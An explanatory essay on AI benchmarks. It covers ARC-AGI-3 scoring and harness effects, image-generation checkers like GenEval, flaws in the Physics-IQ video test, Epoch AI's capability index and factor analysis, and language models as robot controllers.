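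The definition of intelligence is easier to dispute. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by the word. A patient would rather have a surgeon who took 15 years to master an operation than a student who learns fast. Chollet concedes that other definitions may be valid, and that a test of skill is fine when the system is only needed for the task being tested. Efficient learning matters more for general-purpose capability, because nobody can train a system on every task in advance.

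Using novel tasks to measure this efficiency has two problems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built from one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. Chollet admitted in 2019 that nobody had yet shown whether scores on the first version of ARC predicted success at anything else.

The other problem is prior knowledge. In simplified form, Chollet's formula for each task is

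skill × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + practice).

If two systems reach the same skill with the same practice, the one that started out knowing less is more intelligent. But nobody can calculate how much a language model already knew about a puzzle. Chollet therefore recommended comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, which rules out comparing a person with a model trained on much of the internet. ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to avoid this problem by making games to which such knowledge wouldn't apply.

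### How the games work

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play 25 of them, ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test commercial models, and it keeps the other 55 for its competition. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the prompt contains little beyond the goal of winning. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

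The designers also checked that the games differed. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of separate programs for each game.

For the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, usually around ten per game. Each person had one attempt at a game they had never seen. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

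Take an invented level with a purple square, a striped tile and a grey bar across a corridor. By pressing keys, the player discovers that they move the square. Stepping on the tile makes the bar vanish, and going through the gap ends the level. Suppose the median person needs 20 actions, including those spent trying out the keys. An AI's score is the human number divided by its own, squared:

| Actions by the AI | Calculation | Score for the level |
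| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | (20/16)² = 156% | 115%, the maximum |
| 20 | (20/20)² | 100% |
| 40 | (20/40)² | 25% |
| 100 | (20/100)² | 4% |

ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline, so the limit here is 100. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the last counts six times as much as the first, so a model that matches the baseline on the first five but never finishes the last scores 15/21, or 71%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for an hour before making a move without lowering its score.

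An ordinary person would score well below 100%. ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two people finished each one. The results in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts at the public set, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the same records to estimate that the average tester would score 48%.

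### Astra's two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much it reasons:

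| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra at the "max" setting used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

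In its notes, Astra turned each game into logical rules and invented a shorthand for them. One entry records the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player is carrying nothing and facing west.

### Which score is fair

The harness clearly made a large difference to Astra's score, but it can't have supplied all of it, despite Constantin's (2026) headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. In July, OpenAI had tried the same two features, retained reasoning and summaries, with its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, far short of Astra's.

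The adapter also differs from the harnesses that ARC Prize originally set out to exclude, in that it contains no strategy for the games. One of those harnesses, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* cites this as evidence that handcrafted strategies don't carry over to unseen games. With the adapter, by contrast, Astra did almost perfectly across the whole semi-private set.

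After OpenAI's July results, Chollet said he rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

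ARC Prize publishes both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9% score and described the harness in a footnote.

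The adapter score is fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing a game remembers why they made the last move and would probably play badly without that memory. OpenAI found that the official harness in July discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see at most 42 frames.

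Retained reasoning may not be the main cause of the improvement, though. At the "none" setting, where Astra should have had little or no hidden reasoning to retain, the adapter still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Better access to the game's history could explain this, but ARC Prize didn't test the two features separately.

The standard score is still useful for comparing models from different companies, since no company gets its own memory features, but it's less useful for judging whether Astra beats the average person. The 48% estimate comes from the public games and Astra's 62.7% from the semi-private ones. The organisers' documents conflict on which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly harder, while ARC Prize's testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones.

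### What rapid saturation shows

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50%. A model that matched people on only the first, easiest level of every six-level game would have scored nearly 5%, so these models could hardly play the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that newer models still scored below 0.5%. By the end of July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, and about five weeks later Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. AI systems had taken about five years to make much headway on the original ARC benchmark.

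Squaring exaggerates the last part of the rise in scores. A model that finishes every level using twice as many actions as a human scores 25%, and halving its actions raises its score to 100%. But most of the improvement is real, because squaring can't explain the difference between a model that rarely finishes a level and one that finishes nearly all of them.

Leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected models to use actions less efficiently than people even after they could finish the games, because they would need far more exploration. The result is strong evidence that AI systems don't always need huge amounts of trial and error to learn a new task.

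It's weaker evidence about efficiency in Chollet's full sense, because the score counts practice within a game but nothing before it. Developers can generate thousands of similar games and train on them. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this may have happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, since Gemini 3 used their colour code in its reasoning without being told it. ARC Prize's report on Astra mentions no such sign. Practice on the public games should also help less with private games that have different rules, but outsiders can't check what Astra trained on.

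Before any model had done well, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize had also said at launch that a saturated ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that AGI had arrived, and it repeated this after Astra's result, pointing out that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals. This position is consistent with its definition of AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that fails to learn simple games doesn't have that ability, but one that succeeds may still lack most of it.

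### An unfamiliar game and an unfamiliar kitchen

A robot using an unfamiliar coffee machine has some of the same problems as a model playing a new game. It has to try a button, notice what changed, work out how the machine behaves and plan the remaining steps. Both also have to guess at goals nobody has told them, such as washing a dirty cup or stepping on the striped tile.

Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen is in some ways easier than learning an ARC-AGI-3 game. The householder says what they want and can answer questions, and a model trained on thousands of coffee-machine manuals can use that information. Chollet placed a robot that passes the coffee test at his level of "broad generalization", one step below the ability to handle entirely new kinds of task.

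But the kitchen adds difficulties that ARC-AGI-3's designers deliberately left out:

- **Contact:** pressing a key always counts as a press. A robot has to grip a wet cup firmly enough to hold it without knocking over the one beside it. Astra, which solved nearly every game, completed only 4% of RoboDojo's precision tasks when it named gripper targets one at a time.
- **Noise:** the game gives the exact colour of every cell, and the same move in the same state has the same result. In a kitchen, steam hides the cup and a drawer sometimes sticks. Astra's exact notes about coordinates would soon be wrong.
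- **Time pressure:** nothing in the game happens until the player acts. Milk boils over while a robot is thinking.
- **Irreversible mistakes:** a player can restart a level at any time, which counts as a single action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). No action restores a broken coffee pot.

Irreversible mistakes also change what counts as good exploration. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether a glass jug can take boiling water. The robot could find out in one action by pouring some in, or in three by picking the jug up, turning it over and reading the label. Pouring would score better under ARC-AGI-3, since *ARC-AGI-3* treats fewer actions as lower risk, but it could shatter the jug and spill scalding water. Chollet's 2019 paper listed risk as a separate kind of efficiency, which a test could measure by penalizing dangerous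 actions more heavily than safe ones.

ARC Prize could add several of these difficulties to its games without building a robot. It could make keys fail occasionally, let the game continue while the model thinks, or remove undo and restart. Adding physical contact, however, would require at least a good physics simulator. Introducing the difficulties one at a time would show which ones Astra can handle.

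## Image and video generation tests

A model that generates pictures or videos has to depict things like steam, wet cups and sticking drawers convincingly, none of which appear in ARC-AGI-3's games. Some researchers think a model can only do this if it has learned how the world works. If they are right, a test of generated videos could measure part of what a household robot needs without using a robot.

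Three kinds of test are common. Prompt-following tests check whether a picture contains what the user requested. In preference arenas, people vote between two pictures without knowing which models made them. Physics tests compare a generated video with a recording of what really happened.

### One prompt through GenEval

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) introduced one of the most widely used tests of how well image generators follow prompts. It uses software to score every image generated from its 553 short prompts, which come from templates and cover single objects, pairs of objects, counts from two to four, colours and positions.

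Take the prompt "a photo of a red cup and a green chair". The marking has four steps:

1. An object detector, trained on everyday photographs, outlines the objects it recognises. These have to include a cup and a chair.
2. The software cuts out the chair and paints everything outside its outline grey.
3. CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, compares the cut-out with "a photo of a green chair", "a photo of a brown chair" and so on. The best match counts as the chair's colour.
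4. The software does the same for the cup. The picture passes only if both colours are right.

For prompts about number, the software counts the outlines. For prompts about position, it compares the centres of the boxes around the two objects.

If the chair has a slatted back, its outline may include the gaps between the slats. If the wall behind it is brown, step 3 could then return "brown" and fail a correct picture. Ghosh and colleagues knew about this weakness. The software still agreed with people on 83% of pictures, not far below the 88% agreement between people.

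### How the checker fell behind

That agreement didn't last. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, had people mark GenEval pictures from eight models, with three people judging each picture. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Passed by the software | Passed by people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
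| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The software was accurate for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is older than the test, but it failed many good pictures from newer models. These errors also change the ranking, since the software ranks Gemini last of the three newer models and people rank it first. Some errors come from rigid rules. For example, the software is likely to reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the suitcase lies mostly inside the box around the table.

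When the models received longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, people judged 96.7% of Gemini's pictures correct. GenEval is therefore saturated, although its official scores suggest room for improvement. Developers still report those scores. *UniSpark* (2026), published in November, lists recent models with scores from 0.80 to 0.88, and differences that small could easily come from how the pictures were marked.

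In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 images that GenEval's software had marked incorrect and judged 190 of them correct. These figures don't give the software's overall error rate, because GPT-5.5 can also be wrong and it checked only images the software had rejected.

### Harder prompts

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each with three to ten parts. For example, "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five parts. A model that can read images answers one question about each part of the prompt to check the generated image, and the score is based on the probability it assigns to the correct answer.

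GenEval 2 scores a whole prompt by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities that the picture matches each part, because one bad part lowers this more than an ordinary average. Suppose a prompt specifies three pigs but the picture shows only two, and the probabilities are 0.99 for pigs, 0.98 for pink, 0.97 for a sheep, 0.90 for jumping and 0.05 for three. Their ordinary average is 0.78, while their geometric mean (the fifth root of their product) is 0.53. A person marking the whole prompt would still give this picture zero, which may be why Gemini scored 44.6% by the geometric mean when people passed only 31.0% of its pictures.

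The method is better at ranking pictures than at estimating a pass rate. It scores a picture that people passed higher than one that they failed 94.5% of the time.

In the human marking, Qwen-Image did best, getting 85.3% of the parts right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. As with long robot tasks, the chance of getting everything right falls as the number of parts grows. If each part independently had an 85.3% chance of being right, about 38% of whole prompts would be right, averaged over lengths from three to ten parts. Counting, positions and actions such as chasing were the hardest parts.

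Training on similar prompts can raise these scores. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, trained a newer version of Qwen-Image on half of the GenEval 2 prompts, and its score on the other half rose by 11.4 points. Both halves use the same templates and the same 40 objects. The model may well have become better at combining objects in general, but it would be unfair to compare its score with that of a model that hadn't had this training.

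*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) contains 801 much harder prompts, including one for 23 dice that add up to 131 and another for a compass needle that points at the setting sun. The best dedicated image model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, met every hard requirement in 23.9% of the tasks that software could mark. GPT-6 Astra, which drew its pictures by writing code, reached 40.5%, though its pictures were less attractive.

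A language model can also help an image model by rewriting the prompt. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, the overall score of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. Its score rose from 6.5% to 55.8% on prompts that require a calculation, but fell from 18.4% to 12.5% on spatial reasoning. Evidently, the language model could do the calculations in advance but could not make the image model better at perspective. A high prompt-following score may therefore depend heavily on a text model that rewrites the prompts, just as a robot's score may depend heavily on its harness.

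Such pictures are also hard to mark. On 117 difficult questions, an AI judge agreed with people only 68.4% of the time when Hu and colleagues asked it directly. Agreement rose to 91.5% when the software first drew boxes or lines on the picture, such as a box around each die, and calculated the answer from those. The software omits tasks where it can't place the boxes reliably, which happens more often with weaker models. If most of the omitted pictures are bad, the weaker models' scores are too high.

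### Votes between two pictures

Preference arenas avoid the problem of an outdated checker by having people vote for the picture they prefer. They turn the votes into a ranking much as RoboArena does for robots. People can also judge qualities that are hard to write rules for, such as whether a smile looks natural.

The drawback of arena votes is that they combine accuracy with appearance. If the request is for four brown monkeys, a voter who doesn't count may prefer a picture of three in a golden sunset to one of four in flat light. When a request is so easy that both pictures satisfy it, voters have little besides appearance to judge. An arena is therefore a sensible guide for choosing a model to illustrate a brochure, but weaker evidence of whether the model can count.

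Hu and colleagues compared GenOlympiad scores with rankings from three arenas and found a strong correlation, so the models people prefer also tend to follow difficult instructions better. Nano Banana Pro was an exception, leading the image models on GenOlympiad but ranking only in the middle of all three arenas. This could be because voters reward style over accuracy, but one exception is weak evidence for that. Nano Banana Pro also came second of six models when GPT-4.1 rated how attractive their pictures were, so its arena rankings are not obviously due to plain-looking pictures.

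AI judges are cheaper than human voters, but they match people less well on preferences than on questions of fact. In *GenOlympiad*, the AI marking agreed with people on 95.3% of yes-or-no questions. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) had an AI judge choose between two pictures or declare a tie, and it matched people's choices 80.7% of the time, or 92.2% if a near-tie counted as a match. The judge in *Generation Navigator* (2026) agreed with people on about 70.3% of comparisons with a clear winner, where chance would give 50%. The pictures and judges differed, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

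A judge's bias can also spread to the models trained on its output. Li and colleagues told an AI critic to add sunset light whenever it rewrote a prompt, then trained an image model on the critic's output using two existing methods. The share of sunset pictures rose from 2.2% to more than 80%, while the model got little or no better at following prompts.

### Predicting a real experiment

Physics-IQ tests whether a video model can predict what happens next in 66 real experiments with falling balls, dominoes, liquids, magnets and so on. Each was filmed twice from three angles. The model gets the first three seconds of a recording, or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a written description. It then generates the next five seconds.

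The score measures how closely a generated video matches the recording in where, when and how much things move, and in its pixels. Suppose movement covers 100 small squares of the picture in the recording and 80 in the generated video, with 60 in common. Together they cover 120 squares, so the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5. If a second real take of the experiment overlaps the first by 0.7, the model's result is 0.5/0.7, or 71% of the overlap between the real takes. The original score averages three ratios of this kind and subtracts a penalty for pixel errors.

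The best score on the first leaderboard, *Physics IQ Benchmark*, was 29.5%. In June 2026, *Cosmos 3* (2026) reported that NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super scored 43.8% when given one image and 59.7% when given three seconds of video. Generating several videos and having another model choose one raised these scores to 48.9% and 63.4%. *Off-Manifold Refinement* (2026) reports similar gains of just over five points from choosing among four videos.

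However, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found that 69 of the test's 198 prompts were unclear and that 59 of the recordings contained movement unrelated to the experiment. One prompt described a paintbrush on a rotating platform, but only the brush was rotating. After they corrected the prompts, recordings and scoring, the ranking of six models changed considerably. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.46, equivalent to about four of the 15 pairs of models swapping places.

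The second takes, which are supposed to show how much a real experiment varies, have a problem too. Li and Wang (2026) report in *What One Sample Cannot See* that for 14 of the 66 experiments, the second recording from the centre camera is an exact copy of the first.

### Why a blurred video can score higher

Li and Wang also found a more basic flaw in Physics-IQ, which is that it can give worse videos higher scores. The video models they tested start from random noise and refine it in steps. CogVideoX, one of these models, scored 0.301 with the usual 50 steps and 0.356 with only two, although with two steps objects became blurred and often stopped moving too early.

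Many experiments can turn out in more than one way, but the score uses only one recording. For example, a ball that rolls off a ridge might land one metre to the left or one metre to the right, with equal probability. A model that has learned this shows each outcome half the time. It matches the recording in half of its attempts and is two metres off in the rest, so its average squared error is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. A model that always puts the ball in the middle, where it never lands, has a squared error of only 1.

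A score that measures the overlap of movement can reward a model for showing nothing moving. If p is the probability that something really moves, a still frame scores 1 − p on average, because two frames without movement count as a perfect match. If the model's best guess would overlap real movement by 0.3, showing movement scores 0.3p on average. The model therefore scores higher by keeping everything still unless p is at least 77%.

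Li and Wang's correction takes two generated videos and subtracts half the distance between them from their average distance to the recording, so making all its videos alike no longer improves a model's score. It also replaces squared pixel errors with ordinary distances. For the ball, the model that shows both outcomes has an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the model that always shows the middle has an error of 1 − 0 = 1.

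All five models that Li and Wang tested got worse corrected scores with two steps. CogVideoX's score fell from 0.737 to 0.607.

Having judges rate a video without comparing it to a recording avoids this particular incentive. *PhyWorldBench* (Gu, Liu et al., 2026) uses that approach and concludes that video models still can't simulate physics accurately, even when their videos look like real footage.

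### Whether making a scene requires understanding it

One argument for treating these tests as measures of general ability is that a model needs knowledge about the world to predict accurately what happens in a video. To continue a video of a ball rolling towards some dominoes, it has to keep track of where the dominoes are and what happens when objects collide. To also predict videos of cooking, traffic and people arguing, it would need to know much more. Language models acquired knowledge in a similar way, by learning to predict text.

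This argument is convincing for accurate prediction but much less so for realistic appearance. Few viewers know exactly how far a domino should slide, so they will accept any fall that looks familiar. In a video of somebody pouring coffee, the level in the cup should match the amount poured, but a viewer watching the steam may not notice if it doesn't. A model can win votes with such a video without having learned anything reliable about volume.

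More direct evidence comes from asking a video model to solve visual tasks. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Veo 3 by giving it a starting picture and a written instruction, such as to slide a red circle through a maze to a green one. The model had no special training for these tasks and responded with an eight-second video. The researchers generated 18,384 videos. They tried 62 tasks informally, with 12 videos each, and measured performance more carefully on seven tasks.

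Veo 3 solved 78% of mazes on a five-by-five grid in at least one of ten tries, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which was released a few months earlier. It could outline the objects in a photograph about as well as a leading image editor. At tracing edges, it scored 0.77, against 0.90 for a specialised program. It did worse than guessing when it had to work out from an example that a shape should be rotated or reflected.

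The 78% maze score counts the best of ten tries, so it overstates how often the model solves a maze in one. If all the mazes were equally hard, a model that solved each one 14% of the time would reach 78% in ten tries (1 − 0.86¹⁰). If some were easier than others, the average single-try success rate would be higher for the same score. The single-try rate is more relevant to robots, because a robot pouring coffee can't make ten attempts and keep the best one.

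Some of the answers may have come from a language model rather than the video model, because Google's system uses one to rewrite each prompt. Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the sudokus. They found that another language model couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone, which makes this explanation less likely for the mazes. Results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On one pattern-completion task, scores for the best and worst prompts differed by 64 percentage points, so a low score might only mean that nobody had found the right wording.

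Despite these reservations, the study is good evidence that training on video produces visual skills well beyond making videos. It's weaker evidence about household work. Veo 3's failures included showing how to fold laundry and planning how to move a sofa between rooms through a small door. Veo 3 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

### From predicted images to robot movements

World action models use the same kind of prediction to control a robot. The second-place entry in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, by He and colleagues, is built on Cosmos3-Nano, a smaller relative of the model with the Physics-IQ records. The system takes camera images from the previous two seconds and predicts about two seconds of future images and movements together. The robot carries out some of the predicted movements and takes new images, and the system predicts again.

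The kind of hedging that Physics-IQ rewards would be dangerous here. If one plan passes a glass on the left and another on the right, their average goes through the glass. The system from He et al. makes five plans at a time and can either average them or choose the one most similar to the others. Choosing one avoids a path that none of the plans contained.

The second-place finish shows that the approach works. But the leaderboard doesn't list the winner as a world action model, and the system from He and colleagues didn't rely on video prediction alone. They say their comparisons don't isolate every component's contribution.

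The best evidence cited comes from controlled comparisons with a model called Fast-WAM. Removing video prediction from its training hurt performance more than skipping the prediction of future images while the robot was working. Learning to predict video therefore seems to help a policy choose movements, even if it doesn't generate future images each time it acts. One plausible reason is that future images teach the policy what its movements lead to, while demonstrations alone teach it only which movement a person made.

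This doesn't show that a better video predictor makes a better robot controller. Cosmos3-Super set records on Physics-IQ, but when Li and Wang tested the smaller Nano version starting from one image, it scored 0.294, while Wan2.2, another video model, scored 0.396. Wan2.2 also led on the corrected score, 0.766 to 0.725. These tests don't show whether Nano or Wan2.2 would control a robot better, because He and colleagues trained only Nano on the BEHAVIOR demonstrations.

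Researchers could save copies of one video model at several stages of its training, turn each copy into a policy using the same robot demonstrations, and compare the policies' success rates. They could then check whether success rises with the corrected physics score, the original score, or how attractive people find the videos.

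## Whether scores on one kind of test predict scores on another

Nobody has shown that the video models with the best physics scores would make the best robot controllers, and the same doubt applies to other pairs of tests. The choice of test would matter little if they all measured one underlying ability, and a quick written exam could then replace weeks of robot trials. Written tests largely rank models in the same order. There is much less evidence that written scores predict robot scores, and most of it is that newer models beat older ones on both.

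### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, turns a model's results on many benchmarks into a single number. It uses item response theory, a method from education for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

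Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. These are the expected scores:

| Model's ability | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Nobody can observe abilities, difficulties or slopes directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit all the scores together. Suppose a model scores 39% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. The first score suggests an ability of 140 and the second an ability of 150. With only these two scores, and equal noise in both tests, the best fit would be about 149, because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope and so gives more precise information about ability. But a model with an ability of 149 should score 57% on WeirdML, not 39%, so the index number alone would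 not show this model's weakness on that test.

Very different scores can also be consistent with a single level of ability, because tests differ in difficulty. GPT-5 mini, which has an index of about 142 from Epoch AI, scored 78% on a set of school competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The benchmarks include Humanity's Last Exam, the first two versions of ARC-AGI, METR's time horizons, and many tests of programming and computer use. None of them involves a robot, real or simulated. PIQA, a set of written questions about everyday physical situations, comes about as close as any.

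In its index, Epoch AI corrects for some known flaws in the tests. For example, 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's easier tiers had errors, so Epoch AI treats 57% on those tiers as a perfect score. It also uses each model's best result across settings such as reasoning effort.

### How much one factor explains

A single number is a good summary only if scores on different tests rise and fall together. Researchers check this with factor analysis or the closely related principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, this first component captures a share of

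(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

If every pair of four tests has a correlation of 0.9, the first principal component explains 92.5% of the variance in standardized scores. It still explains 25% if the tests are completely uncorrelated, so a high share is less impressive when there are few tests.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first component captured 90% of the variation among 19 models on five well-known tests. The figure is usually lower with more models and more varied tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Krakauer cites an earlier result of about 66% for 591 models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half, using data from the index. *CogBattery* (2026), which gave 54 models tasks from cognitive psychology, reports 39%. In people,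 the first component usually captures 40% to 60%.

Researchers agree less about what remains. In Epoch AI's data, models score higher on the second component if they are good at operating computers and doing office tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, but it was only just distinguishable from noise. Krakauer sees a different split in recent models, between long chains of reasoning and broad recall, but that analysis covers only four models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) finds evidence for five factors, and the *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to the choice of tests.

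Some of the agreement between tests also comes from comparing models of very different ages. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. Suppose two tests each rank three old models and three new ones. Both place every new model above every old one, but the second test reverses the first test's order within each group. Their rank correlation across all six models is 0.54 even though they disagree about every pair from the same generation, so the correlation wouldn't help someone choose between this year's models.

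### Why the factor says little about omitted tests

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each and the scores rise together. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics.

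In the deep world, scores on a test that nobody has trained for should rise along with scores on all the others, whereas in the contingent world they would rise only after somebody trained for that test.

Factor analysis of written tests can't show whether written scores predict robot scores, because it uses only the correlations between the tests in the sample. If five written tests all correlate with each other at 0.875, the first component accounts for 90% of the variation, whether robot scores follow the written scores perfectly or not at all. If we add a robot test that is uncorrelated with the other five, the first component still accounts for 75%. A reader who saw only the 75% could easily take it as proof of a general ability that includes robot control.

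We also can't assume that test scores correlate in AI systems as they do in people. In *CogBattery*, working-memory tasks had a correlation of 0.32 in people but only 0.08 in language models. The samples also exclude trained robot policies, most of which can't process a written test.

Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual test and seeing whether its scores follow the common factor. Robot control is a good candidate, although outsiders can't check how much robot data a language model was trained on.

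### Successive Claude models as robot controllers

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July, tested twelve language models on controlling simulated robots. Six of the models were versions of Claude. Depending on the test, a model chose each small movement itself, wrote a program to control the robot, trained a new control policy, or supervised an existing one.

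The overall score, which averages many tasks and robots, rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. The most consistent gains came when the model gave high-level commands and a trained policy moved the joints. When models steered a four-legged robot this way, scores jumped with Opus 4.5 and again with Mythos Preview, but barely changed in between. During that plateau, some skills improved and others declined. Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn, but its score for getting around invisible walls fell from 15% to 3%.

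Newer models also wrote better programs for keeping the four-legged robot balanced. No model got the humanoid robot to stand up from the floor. On simple tasks such as balancing a pendulum, most newer Claude models did little better than older ones on the first try, but they learned more from their failures.

Progress was slowest when models controlled a robot arm directly. On 40 kitchen tasks from LIBERO, with five attempts at each, their success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5% (11 of 200 attempts). Newer models were better at reaching and grasping objects, but to succeed they also had to line up the gripper, carry the object and put it in the right place. A model with a 55% chance of getting through each of five stages would complete the task 5% of the time.

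Much of the difficulty seems to have been judging position. When Berman and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a cursor it could place on the camera image to find out what was at that point and how far away it was, its success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Neither depth maps nor more reasoning made much difference. So the models could probably work out roughly what to do, but not precisely where to do it. The 5.5% ceiling is also out of date, since GPT-6 Astra later succeeded in nearly half of its attempts at four tasks from the harder LIBERO-Plus.

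A model's score at controlling a robot arm doesn't reliably predict even its score on the same arm with different controls. Mythos Preview had the highest success rate when it moved the arm directly, but it was worse than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at supervising a trained policy on the 40 kitchen tasks, because it too often overrode movements that would have worked. All the models did worse as supervisors than the policy did alone. On three new tasks that the policy couldn't do by itself, however, Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed in a significant share of attempts.

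### General scores beside robot scores

Two later studies tested some of the leading models of autumn 2026. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 48 simulated scenes in which a two-armed robot has to apply familiar skills to changed requests. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used a real two-armed robot and six tasks from RoboDojo, allowed up to 40 actions per attempt, and gave partial credit.

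The table compares these results with ARC Prize's scores for the same models on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that serves here as a rough measure of general ability. ARC-AGI-2 is also one of the tests in Epoch AI's index. ARC Prize lists Astra together with the other GPT-6 models. All the numerical robot scores come from runs with high reasoning effort.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | ManipScope, simulated (success) | Six tasks, real arms (partial credit) |
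| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 99.95% | 76.4% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.3% | — | 62.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.5% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.0% | 24.4% | in the stronger five of nine models |

The four models rank in the same order on ARC-AGI-2 and ManipScope. This would happen by chance one time in 24, so it is weak evidence that puzzle scores predict robot scores. Gemini 4 Argon ranks third on both tests but first on the real robot arms.

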